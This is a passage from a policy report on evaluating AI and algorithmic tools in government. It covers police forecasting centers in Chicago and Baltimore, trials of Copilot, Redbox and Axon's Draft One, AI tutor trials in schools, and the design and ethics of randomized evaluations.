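All six districts got much the same technology, so having it cannot explain why only District 7 improved, though the way officers and commanders used it might. Kapustin and colleagues treat the centers as a change in management, because the districts got neither more officers nor a new policing strategy. But the cameras, sensors and forecasts arrived with the analysts and meetings, so synthetic control can estimate only their combined effect. The sensors are unlikely to have caused the improvement, since the evaluation of Chicago's gunshot detection found no overall fall in shootings.

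HunchLab offers a better test because it chose locations partly at random. For each eight-hour shift, it showed officers four boxes in every beat, each about 300 meters on a side. It picked the boxes by lottery, giving better odds to those with higher predicted risk. Commanders were supposed to have officers with no calls to answer spend an extra 10–15 minutes in the nearest box.

Kapustin and colleagues compared 34,884 boxes shown to officers with similar boxes that were not shown, often the same box on another day that week. Officers spent about 10 minutes per shift in the boxes they were not shown and only 12 seconds longer in the boxes they were shown. In District 7, the difference was 26 seconds.

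The researchers measured gunfire by sensor alerts, which do not depend on whether an officer is nearby to hear a shot. They could not distinguish the effect of patrol time on alerts from zero. The point estimate for District 7 implies that 26 extra seconds of patrol reduced gunfire in and around a box by a fifth, which is hard to believe, and the confidence interval also includes a large increase in gunfire.

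The lottery therefore provides little reason to credit the forecasts with District 7's improvement. But it measures only the effect of showing a particular box, so it could miss part of the effect of having HunchLab. Officers may have learned which boxes appeared often and visited them on other days too, and commanders may have used the forecasts to plan operations elsewhere.

The evidence that management explains the differences is also thin. Kapustin and colleagues argue that some commanders failed to get their officers to follow the forecasts, because the estimated extra time in displayed boxes ranged from 26 seconds in District 7 to below zero in District 15. But these estimates are so imprecise that chance could easily produce that range. A standard test for differences between the six districts, using the published standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.55.

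District 7's commander also urged officers to have friendly contacts with residents, and officers there recorded far more of these contacts than officers in the other districts did. Patrols became more concentrated on main roads. Either change could have reduced shootings, although some of the gap in recorded contacts may reflect better record-keeping. With only one clearly successful district, nobody can tell whether its commander, its center or some local event explains its success.

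### Contaminated donors in Flint

A donor is contaminated if the program affects it too. Suppose that in the first example, officers from the new center also prevented three shootings in donor B. Without their help, B would have had 15 shootings instead of 12, and the synthetic figure would have been 11 instead of 10. The true effect on the adopting district would be −2 shootings, but the estimate would be −1. If the program pushed crime into a donor, the estimate would exaggerate the benefit.

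This problem arose in Flint, Michigan, where the state police began extra patrols in 2012 in areas that analysts chose from maps of violent crime. About a quarter of the program's traffic stops took place outside those areas. In *A quasi-experimental synthetic control evaluation of a place-based police-directed patrol intervention*, Rydberg, McGarrell and colleagues (2018) therefore built one comparison from other parts of Flint and another from Detroit.

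One study of patrols used micro-synthetic control, which weights many small areas so that their combined history and population match those of the treated area. Compared with synthetic areas built from Flint, the patrols were associated with an increase in aggravated assaults. The Detroit comparison suggested a similar increase, along with a possible reduction in robberies. A simpler comparison within the city had seemed more promising, with violent crime falling by 19% in the patrolled areas and 7% elsewhere.

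The increase in assaults appeared in both comparisons, so spillover within Flint probably does not explain it. More patrols may have led police to record more assaults. Detroit was not an ideal donor either, because it took part in the same state initiative against violent crime, though with its own strategy.

### Baltimore's intelligence centers

In 2018, Baltimore began opening district intelligence centers modeled on Chicago's. *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (Lawrence, Peterson and March, 2025) used micro-synthetic control to evaluate four of them with crime data from April 2013 to June 2023. The effects varied between districts, but the centers were generally associated with more recorded crime, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors.

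Lawrence and colleagues think the centers probably helped police detect and record crimes they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible, particularly for outdoor crimes, but a real increase in crime would look the same in police records. Police records of shootings are more complete, but in Baltimore the method is least reliable for shootings.

This happens because the donor pool is so large. For each treated district, the five districts without centers supplied about 7,000 blocks. *MicroSynth*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package mlsynth, describes a re-analysis of the study's data that matched each district's crime in each of the 62 thirty-day periods before a center opened, along with 21 characteristics of its population and property. That makes about 84 conditions for 7,000 unknown weights. Many sets of weights can satisfy every condition exactly and still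 give different predictions.

The re-analysis compared two software programs on 28 of the study's 32 models, and both matched past crime exactly. Their predicted totals after the centers opened typically differed by about 0.5% for common crimes but by about 12% for shootings. If a district had 100 shootings, one program might predict 100 without the center and the other 112. An evaluator would then report either no effect or an 11% reduction, depending on the software. The published study matched past crime less strictly, which would leave even more sets of weights to choose from.

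The study had thousands of blocks but only nine districts, and blocks in the same district are not independent comparisons because they share a commander and are often affected by the same local events. Placebo tests for this method usually combine randomly chosen donor blocks into imaginary treated areas. Kapustin and colleagues point out that these areas lack the geographic structure of a real one. Events that affect a whole district would tend to average out in them, so the tests may make chance differences between districts look significant.

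Baltimore officials had to decide about the centers more than five years before the evaluation came out. The Trace's *Baltimore Hits Pause on Gun Violence Command Centers* (2020) reports that the city had been about to expand them when they lost the support of the city council president.

The Baltimore results are even weaker evidence about the effects of software than Chicago's. According to a case study by PSP, a US Department of Justice program for cities with high rates of violence, each center employs data analysts, police officers, prosecutors and caseworkers. The Trace describes staff who gather tips from informants and track the anniversaries of homicides. Such a team could uncover more crime with or without forecasting software, so we cannot tell from the increase in recorded crime whether any algorithm helped.

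## Trials of language-model assistants in schools and government offices

Chicago and Baltimore introduced their centers one police district at a time, so evaluators had only a few districts to compare. Language-model assistants draft, summarize and answer questions in ordinary language. They are easier to test in a randomized trial because an agency can give one to some employees and not others, but deciding what to measure is harder than assigning the assistants.

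Language-model assistants are harder to evaluate than a risk score, which a judge uses for one decision that an evaluator can follow to an outcome such as a missed hearing. Staff use an assistant for whatever tasks they choose, and most of that work leaves no record of how long it took or how good it was, so evaluators often ask staff to estimate the time they saved. Vendors also update the models every few months, sometimes during a trial, so the results may describe a product that no longer exists.

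### Copilot at the UK trade department

In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the UK's Department for Business and Trade reports that from October to December 2024 it gave 1,000 members of staff licenses for Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. About 70% of the licenses went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of UK-based staff.

The department drew the random sample to make the license holders more representative, not to compare them with staff who did not receive one. Because it gave out about 300 licenses by lottery, it could have run a randomized trial at little extra cost by measuring the same outcomes for 300 other randomly chosen staff.

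Most of the data come from diaries. For one week in November, license holders listed each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department got 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers supplied 82% of them, which implies that roughly 35% of volunteers responded, compared with 18% of the random sample. The department treated the respondents as representative because the two groups were about equally satisfied, but only about 54 diaries came from the random sample.

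The diaries covered 1,424 uses of Copilot, most often to transcribe or summarize meetings. The department sensibly corrected the estimated time savings. If an official spends half an hour making an image with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours without it, her diary shows a saving of 1.5 hours. But if she never uses the image, or made it only because she had Copilot, the department counts the half hour as lost. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on images into a loss of half an hour. It may be too strict for tasks that officials did only because they had Copilot, since some of them were probably worth doing.

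To check the diaries, the department also observed six staff with Copilot and five without it as they did short tasks. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time saved, from diaries | Time saved, from observation | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research or reports | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.0 | 2.5 |
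| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyzing data | 36 minutes | 4 minutes lost | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each observed figure comes from only a few people, and the department did not assign Copilot at random, so differences in skill could explain any of them. Still, the observed staff without Copilot took less than eight minutes to write an email, so nobody could have saved the 12 minutes reported in the diaries on that task. The emails in the diaries may have been longer, or staff may have overestimated how long they would have taken without Copilot.

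The department found no robust evidence that time savings led to higher productivity, though it collected little data on this. Some staff said they spent the saved time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. In an average week, about a third of license holders did not use Copilot. The savings in the table apply only to tasks for which someone used Copilot, whereas an intention-to-treat estimate would also include the license holders who did not use it.

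### Redbox

The department also tested Redbox, a language-model tool it had adapted from a version built elsewhere in government. *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) described promising early outcomes in November 2024, before the formal trial, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025.

In *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for evaluating Redbox. Most Redbox users would answer a survey before and after getting access and keep a diary for a week. The evaluators would then use diaries and interviews to compare Redbox with Copilot among staff who had both. The plan relied on what staff reported. It did not include observing staff as they did tasks with Redbox, or a comparison group without an assistant.

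Surveying people before and after they get access to a tool can show whether it met their expectations. It is a weak way to measure time savings, because workloads also change over a few months, particularly as the UK financial year ends in March. Comparing Redbox with Copilot could help the department choose between them, but could not show whether either was better than having no assistant.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) came out on September 28, 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then, according to the department's *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), it had renamed the tool DBT Assist and replaced the blank chat window with tools for specific tasks, such as checking documents before they go to ministers. The government had also replaced the department. The evaluation may still help officials understand how staff respond to such tools, but it cannot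 measure the redesigned tool's effect.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

Each diary entry compares a duration that someone experienced with one they had to imagine. The imagined duration is the counterfactual, which evaluators normally work hard to estimate.

People's guesses about how much time AI saves them can be very wrong. *The confidence interval*, a speech by an Australian minister (Leigh, 2026), describes a randomized trial published in 2025 by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers brought 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

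Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI saved her 20% of the time must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. In a diary like the department's, she would record a saving of 30 minutes, although AI had added 19.

METR's trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time or slows them down, so an evaluator cannot assume that self-reported savings are only somewhat exaggerated. The trial does not show that AI slows officials down, because its participants were developers working on projects they knew well, with tools that are now out of date. METR's follow-up in February 2026 suggested that newer tools help more, though its results were inconclusive.

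In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a regression to estimate that Copilot saved staff 19 minutes a day. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that the trial had 3,549 participants, all in central office roles. A regression can adjust for recorded differences between people, but if staff estimated the times themselves, it will reproduce their errors, and surveying more people doesn't solve that problem. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. This is good evidence that staff like Copilot, which may be reason enough to buy it, but it doesn't show that they get more done.

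### Drafting police reports

Police reports are easier to study because officers write many of them and researchers can measure the time spent on each. The body-camera company Axon sells Draft One, which uses a language model to draft a report from the camera's audio. The officer then checks and completes the draft.

Police departments have reported large time savings. According to KQED, a California public broadcaster, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, a 65% reduction. Proof News reports in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that Axon advertises a testimonial from the same department claiming an 82% reduction. Neither figure comes from a randomized comparison. If officers used the software mainly for simple incidents, those reports would have been quicker to write anyway.

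The first independent study of Draft One, *No Man's Hand* (2024), was a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports in a medium-sized police department. The researchers, who had registered their analysis plan in advance, found that the software did not significantly change how long each report took. A difference-in-differences analysis of 6,084 reports written over a year led to the same conclusion. Ian Adams, one of the researchers and a former police officer, told Proof News that he had expected the software to save time, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against it.

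Checking drafts may take up the time that police officers save on typing. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and their deputy chief said that reviewing drafts had reduced the time saved, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Civil servants using Copilot also said that checking the result took longer than usual in about 30% of cases where they used it for slides or for reviewing code.

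The trial took place in one department with software from 2024, and a newer model might need less correction. Draft One might also improve the quality of reports. Axon, which makes Draft One, ran its own study of quality, in which 24 outside experts each reviewed ten reports without knowing whether the software had helped to write them. The blinding strengthens the study, but Axon has an interest in the result. A police department would need to measure both time and quality, because officers can finish sooner by checking less.

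### Two trials of AI tutors in schools

Schools already test their students, so evaluators can use test scores instead of relying on impressions. Even so, two randomized trials reported in 2026 produced quite different estimates.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers in half the classrooms to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half their math lessons, while the other classrooms continued as usual. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website, with students who were behind in math at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo responds with guiding questions rather than answers.

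| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on math scores, in standard deviations (95% interval) | +0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) | +0.06 per school year (−0.01 to 0.13) |
| Unit of randomization | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons without Gemini | Usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software |
| Use | About 15 hours with Gemini over one term | About 11 hours on Khan Academy in the second year, mostly without messaging the tutor |
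| Supervision | Teacher-led lessons, with a monitor at every school | Individual practice in small groups led by a teacher or specialist |
| Test | Written for the trial by an outside firm | The district's regular test |

Chance could explain the difference between the two estimates, which is about 0.20 standard deviations with a standard error of about 0.12. The Sierra Leone trial had many students but only 48 classrooms, so its result is compatible with a gain as small as the one in Tennessee.

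If the difference is real, take-up is the most likely reason. In Tennessee, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students had to decide to ask for help. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this didn't detectably change how often students used it.

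Lessons in Sierra Leone centered on the tutor. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. As a result, 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms got at least the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. The gain per hour was about twice as large as in Tennessee, where many of the hours on Khan Academy involved no AI.

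Students may not use an AI tutor even when supervised. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools that had set aside time for it. Nearly half of the children working independently never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to keep children engaged raised average use by only one to four minutes a week. The Sierra Leone teachers may have succeeded because they built whole lessons around the tutor instead of encouraging students to use it.

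The choice of test may also have mattered. Half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics from the weeks of the trial, so that test was probably better than Tennessee's general one at detecting recent learning. The unit of randomization probably mattered less. Many teachers in Sierra Leone taught both kinds of classroom, and if they had carried ideas from one to the other, the measured effect would have been smaller than the true effect.

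Neither trial isolates the effect of the AI. Students in Sierra Leone also got devices, partners and a new lesson structure. Those in Tennessee also got Khan Academy's practice exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low note that their gain per hour was similar to estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a better test of the AI itself. More than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district took part, some using practice software with AI and others the same software without it. Those with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. On a test a week later, there were marginally significant gains when the AI was part of a program that made students master one exercise before starting the next.

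### Effects on students who used the tutor

Both school trials also reported larger estimated effects for students who took part. Google and Fab AI report that completing 12 hours with Gemini raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations. This is roughly the overall gain divided by the share of students who reached 12 hours (0.258 / 0.69). The calculation assumes that students who fell short gained nothing, which is implausible for someone who did 11 hours. The same report estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, or about 0.19 for 12 hours, which is half the other estimate.

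Khan Academy's founder wrote that he wanted to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the Tennessee results (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). This is the second-year intention-to-treat estimate, 0.084, divided by 61%, the share of student records in which the student was still in the remedial program. If students who had caught up and left kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. A school district deciding whether to pay for the program should use the intention-to-treat estimate, since its own students will also leave.

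A large gain can also depend on who takes the final test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that an AI tutor for science students in England raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations, but 31% of the students who started the trial did not take the final test (33% of the comparison group and 28% of the tutor group). If the missing students in the tutor group were typical of their group, the missing comparison students would have had to score one standard deviation above the comparison students who took the test to erase the gain. A difference that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gain. In Sierra Leone, only 8% of the students who took the first test missed the last one, and the AEA RCT Registry entry for the trial states that dropping out was unrelated to having the tutor.

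### Testing students without the AI

An AI tutor can reduce learning if students let it do work they would have learned from. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. Officials may similarly lose skills after long use of a decision tool, but for students, acquiring the skill is the purpose of the work.

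At universities, final grades are a convenient outcome measure but less uniform than scores on a common test. Some instructors mark more strictly than others, so in a small trial, the comparison between sections could shift noticeably if chance put more of the strict instructors on one side. If instructors instead graded every section on a curve with the same average, average grades would not differ between sections even if the tutor did serious harm.

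*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measures learning with uncurved scores from assessments on which students could not use AI, typically supervised pen-and-paper exams. It compares each class with its own historical results and finds a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes and may have rethought their teaching in the process, so the gain could partly come from better courses.

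The comparison group in a university trial is hard to define because students without the official tutor can use a commercial chatbot. The trial then measures the difference between the university's tutor and whatever students would have used instead. If the comparison students rely on a chatbot that gives them answers, a tutor that withholds answers could look helpful only because it does less harm. To interpret the result, researchers would need to know which kinds of AI the comparison group used and how much they used them.

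## Choosing a design before a system is switched on

Many of the evaluations with unclear results were flawed before data collection began. The UK trade department gave out about 300 Copilot licenses by lottery but did not measure the same outcomes for staff who did not get one. Chicago put its gunshot sensors in the most violent districts first, which left only calmer districts for comparison. An agency that plans its evaluation before launch can still choose who gets the system and when.

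Randomizing is easier with software than with most policies, because an agency can control access precisely. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* lists three things to randomize: who gets access, when they get it, and who is encouraged to use a system that is open to everyone. Encouragement is the easiest to arrange but needs the most people. If extra training raises use from 40% to 60% of staff, it changes whether only a fifth of them use the system. The measured effect is then a fifth of the effect of use, and the trial needs about 25 times as many people to detect it as it would if the training changed everyone's use.

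### What each design needs

The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central handbook on evaluation, tells evaluators to check first whether they can assign the system at random, to individuals, to groups or in sequence. If they can't, they should look for a cutoff, a comparison group with data from before and after, or a long enough history to build a synthetic control. If none of these is possible, the book suggests theory-based methods, which assemble evidence about how a change came about but don't give a precise effect size.

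| Design | What it needs | Assumption | Effect it measures | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize cases | Thousands of cases; control over each one | One case does not affect another | Average effect of access | Too few cases to detect a small effect |
| Randomize officials or sites | Dozens of officials or sites | They do not affect one another | Effect of access, including changed habits | Too few officials or sites |
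| Switch on and off at random | A few sites and many periods | Effects fade before the next switch | Effect of short-term access | Carryover between periods |
| Randomize start dates | A dozen or more sites; control over timing | Sites do not change before they start | Effect during the rollout | No untreated sites left to show long-term effects |
| Regression discontinuity | Thousands of cases near a strict cutoff | Nothing else changes at the cutoff | Effect on cases near the cutoff | Too few cases near the cutoff |
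| Difference-in-differences | Several adopters and non-adopters; several periods of history | Parallel trends | Average effect on adopters | Sites adopt during a crisis |
| Synthetic control | One or a few adopters, about 20 donors, years of history | The past match would have continued | Effect on the adopting site | No good match, or too few donors |

The number of units often determines the design. A police force with six districts has too few to randomize by district, but it can switch patrol lists every week. A court with one judge can randomize cases, but it will not learn how other judges would use the score.

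An agency that plans to use a cutoff can often estimate a system's effect better by adding a small lottery. Suppose a school can tutor 100 students and would normally take the 100 with the highest risk scores. It could instead tutor the top 70 and fill the other 30 places by lottery from the next 60 students. Evaluators could then compare the 30 students who won places with the 30 who did not, without having to assume how outcomes change with risk score on either side of a cutoff.

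The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation*, advice for police forces in England and Wales, also calls a randomized trial the most robust method. It suggests difference-in-differences when a trial would take too long or cost too much, or when the tool arrives with many other changes. The last reason is weak, because difference-in-differences would mix the tool's effect with the effects of the other changes. A trial could isolate the tool's effect if all police stations made the other changes but only some received the tool.

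### The order of decisions

The guidance on AI interventions gives an invented example in which officers in a government department check grant applications, which come with photographs as evidence, and new software flags possible fraud. The department should begin by stating its estimand, because otherwise an evaluator could end up just counting the applications the software flags. The estimand might be how the software changes the share of ineligible applications that get money, among all applications in the first year, compared with officers who check the photographs unaided.

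The next step is to choose an outcome measure that the system cannot distort. In the example, officers with the software reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups. If that share is 8%, there are about 160 successful appeals with the software and 80 without it. The equal shares therefore don't support the guidance's conclusion that the software did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

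Appeals are also a poor measure because some honest applicants never appeal, and a letter that mentions fraud might discourage more of them. The department could instead ask independent reviewers to check a random sample of accepted and rejected applications from both groups, without telling them which ones the software had flagged. This would cost more than counting appeals, but it would measure both kinds of mistake.

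Before launch, the department should run the software silently and log its output for every case. It should keep logging output for the comparison group during the trial, as the researchers did in Dane County and in the Swiss refugee trial. The log shows how often staff and software disagree, which the department needs for its power calculation.

Suppose staff and the software disagree in 20% of cases, and managers expect staff to follow the software in half of those. If each changed decision lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points, the overall rate of bad outcomes falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 1 percentage point. If 20% of cases normally end badly, a trial needs about 25,000 cases in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. An agency with 5,000 cases a year would need ten years to reach that total. It could run a joint trial with other agencies, or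 accept that it can measure only changes in decisions.

The *Magenta Book* tells evaluators to publish their power calculations, and to aim for higher power when a policy is expensive, irreversible or potentially harmful. It also warns that small studies risk false positives. A larger share of the positive results from small studies are false, because small studies detect fewer of the tools that work, while useless tools appear to work just as often as in large studies. Suppose evaluators test 100 tools, of which 20 work, and 5% of the useless ones appear to have an effect by chance. With 80% power, they get 16 true positives and 4 false ones. With 20% power, they get 4 of each.

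The unit of randomization also affects power. If the grants department has 12 officers, comparing six with six will reveal little. Over 20 working days, it could instead give the software to a different random half of the officers each day, which yields 120 officer-days in each group (the guidance counts only 60). Randomizing single applications would give still more units, but officers would then switch constantly between two ways of working, which the guidance warns may confuse them and make the trial unlike normal use. A sensible rule is to randomize the smallest unit that still contains most of the spillover. A day is long enough only if using the software doesn't change how officers work on later days.

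The agency should register its analysis plan before it sees any outcomes. The new edition of the *Magenta Book* recommends registering protocols in advance and sharing code, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). In the plan, the agency should specify the main outcome, the period, the subgroups and the reasons for excluding a case, as well as which results would lead it to expand, change or stop using the system. Dane County began showing the bail score in every eligible case before it had even an interim report from its trial, so the trial could not inform that decision.

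The College of Policing advises forces to hire an independent evaluator for higher-risk tools, interview staff about how they used the tool, track what officers did with any time they saved, and send the College the results, whatever they are. It also suggests asking the supplier to pay for an independent evaluation, since good results would help it sell to other forces. Because this gives the supplier a reason to want favourable results, a force that takes the money should register the plan, hold the data and keep the right to publish.

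### Software versions

An evaluation can outlast the version of the software it began with. Suppose a tool reduces errors by 2 percentage points for six months and then, after an update, by 6 points for the next six. The average effect over the trial would be 4 points, which is not the effect of either version.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the software throughout the trial, including its cutoffs, any language model instructions and the screens staff see. The agency can write this into the contract. It should finish most of its improvements before the trial starts. The UK government's *Magenta Book* encourages small rounds of testing and revision, which it calls Test and Learn, but says they do not replace an evaluation of the finished system.

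Freezing the AI system during a trial can leave a security fault unfixed, and language models improve so quickly that the frozen version may be obsolete when the results arrive. If the agency has to update the system, it should record the version used in each case. A randomized trial has a comparison group throughout, so evaluators can estimate a separate effect for each version from the months when it was in use. If each version handles half the cases, each estimate has a margin of error about 40% wider than an estimate from the whole trial. The difference between the two estimates could also reflect growing experience among staff. To measure the effect of the update alone, the agency would have to assign the old and new versions at random for a while.

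Software updates are a bigger problem in a staggered rollout, because sites that join later begin with a newer version. If the system seems to work better at those sites, the cause could be the newer version or differences between the sites.

When developers retrain a model on a schedule, the retraining can be part of the estimand. The Swiss result for GeoMatch, for example, applies to a procedure for updating and using the model, which is also what the government would adopt. Under the guidance on AI interventions, evaluators should in every case name the model, explain how staff used it, and repeat the evaluation as the system changes.

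### Is it fair to randomize?

Under random assignment, chance decides who misses out on a tool that helps or who is subjected to one that does harm. Few of these people have agreed to this, and a defendant cannot choose another court. Randomizing also raises a legal concern, because public bodies are generally supposed to treat like cases alike and to have reasons for their decisions.

The guidance on AI interventions advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee while they design a trial. Its assessment of the grants example lists no ethical reason against randomizing, but the example includes a risk that the software could make officers reject eligible people, who would probably see this as an ethical problem.

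One reply is that most trials randomize only the information an official sees, and the official still makes the decision and can give reasons for it. This is a partial answer at best, because a trial is hardly worth running unless the score changes decisions, and when it does, random assignment affects who goes to jail. An agency also can't withhold a score that the law requires staff to use.

A stronger reply is that nobody knows whether the tool helps, so withholding it deprives no one of a known benefit, and launching it everywhere would expose more people to the same unknown risk. The results from Dane County and Los Angeles suggest that this uncertainty is usually real. But even when the average effect is uncertain, the effect on a particular person may be predictable. A defendant with a long record, for example, can reasonably expect a risk score to count against him. Uncertainty also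 shrinks as results come in, so the agency should set dates in advance for checking whether the tool is doing harm.

Limited capacity can justify a lottery as well. If a department has 300 licenses for 1,000 staff, drawing names is at least as fair as serving whoever asks first. This argument is weaker for scores, which cost almost nothing to copy. The scarce resource is usually what follows the score, such as a tutor or an inspector, and some people need it more than others. A weighted lottery, like the one Chicago's police used to choose patrol boxes, can give those with greater need better odds while keeping some randomness.

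An agency can also randomize the order of its rollout, in what is called a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose 12 offices will get a system, and three of them, drawn by lot, start at the beginning of each quarter. For the first nine months, some offices have the system while others are still waiting, so evaluators can compare the two groups within each quarter. Every office eventually gets the system. The lottery also prevents the agency from choosing the most troubled offices to go first. Agencies often lack the trainers to start everywhere at once, so a staggered rollout may cause little extra delay.

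But this reply assumes that every office should eventually get the system. If the system is harmful, the schedule spreads the harm to all 12 offices. The agency can reduce this risk by pausing after the second group and continuing only if the results are acceptable, though managers who have promised the system to every office may find it hard to stop. Evaluators also can't measure effects that take more than nine months to appear.

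### Randomizing between two defensible scores

In the college-admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, every applicant got a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The researchers thought it would be unethical to show admissions officers a deliberately unfavorable score, so they built both models the same way, training one on one year of past applications and the other on two. Officers saw the score as a number from 1 to 10, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone. An ethics board approved the study.

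For the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out substantial sensitivity to the score. That is true in percentage points, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points, the top of the interval, would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

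The ethical argument also has gaps. The model trained on two years of data did slightly better in both validation tests, although Lee and colleagues had reason to fear that older data would make it less reliable in a new year. It also gave higher scores, by about half a point on average, to applicants from underrepresented minorities and to those whose parents had not attended college. The choice between the models was therefore not neutral between groups, even though the experiment found no significant effect on admissions for either group. Lee and colleagues concede that applicants who got the less favorable score "bore a real consequence of the design".

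This design suits only an agency that has already decided to use a score and is choosing between two models or two cutoffs. A null result is also hard to interpret, because officers may have ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences.

### The UK test of benefit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps staff choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the test on November 19, along with concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but a review can be a burden even for someone whose claim turns out to be correct.

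A month earlier, the department had said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews check whether people are getting the right amount, and a case can be selected because the claimant may be getting too little.

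For case reviews, the department already has a way of selecting claims at risk of being incorrect, so the test would be most informative if it compared the model with that method. The department made a different comparison in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, where it defended an earlier model that assessed the risk of requests for advance payments. It compared that model with doing nothing and with demanding evidence from every applicant.

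The department could randomly split the eligible claims in half, then use the model to choose 2,000 for review from one half and the present method to choose 2,000 from the other. Reviewers should not know how each claim was chosen, since they might look harder at one the model had flagged. If they find mistakes in 20% of the claims chosen by the present method and 25% of those chosen by the model, about 1,100 reviews in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This trial would be much cheaper than most of those in courts and policing, because every review produces an outcome.

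The department should also review a random sample of all claims, whatever their score. Otherwise, because of selective labels, it won't learn how many incorrect claims the model misses. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) puts fraud in advance payments at £20–85 million in 2021/22 and £0–60 million in 2024/25, and attributes the imprecision to the lack of a formal program of random checks. Because the ranges overlap, fraud may not have fallen.

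A random sample is also necessary for testing bias. The October answer responded to a member of Parliament who had asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, such as race or disability. Outcomes of selected claims are not enough to test for bias, because evaluators need to know how often the model selects *correct* claims from each group. Calculating that requires an estimate of how many correct claims each group has.

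The overall fraud rate would be a poor outcome measure. The department told Parliament that benefit fraud had fallen from a peak of 3.0% in 2021/22 to 2.2%, and took this as evidence of strong controls. But the department was also hiring staff, extending reviews and gaining new legal powers, and some of the fall may be regression to the mean.

An evaluation should also measure savings directly. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that the reviews had initially delivered a return of seven to one, then corrected himself to say that the department had expected that return. An evaluation should count the money that reviews actually save, the underpayments they correct, and any payments that staff wrongly stop and later restore. To learn how reviews affect claimants, the department could choose at random which claims to review among those that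 only just qualify for review, then survey both the claimants it reviewed and those it didn't.
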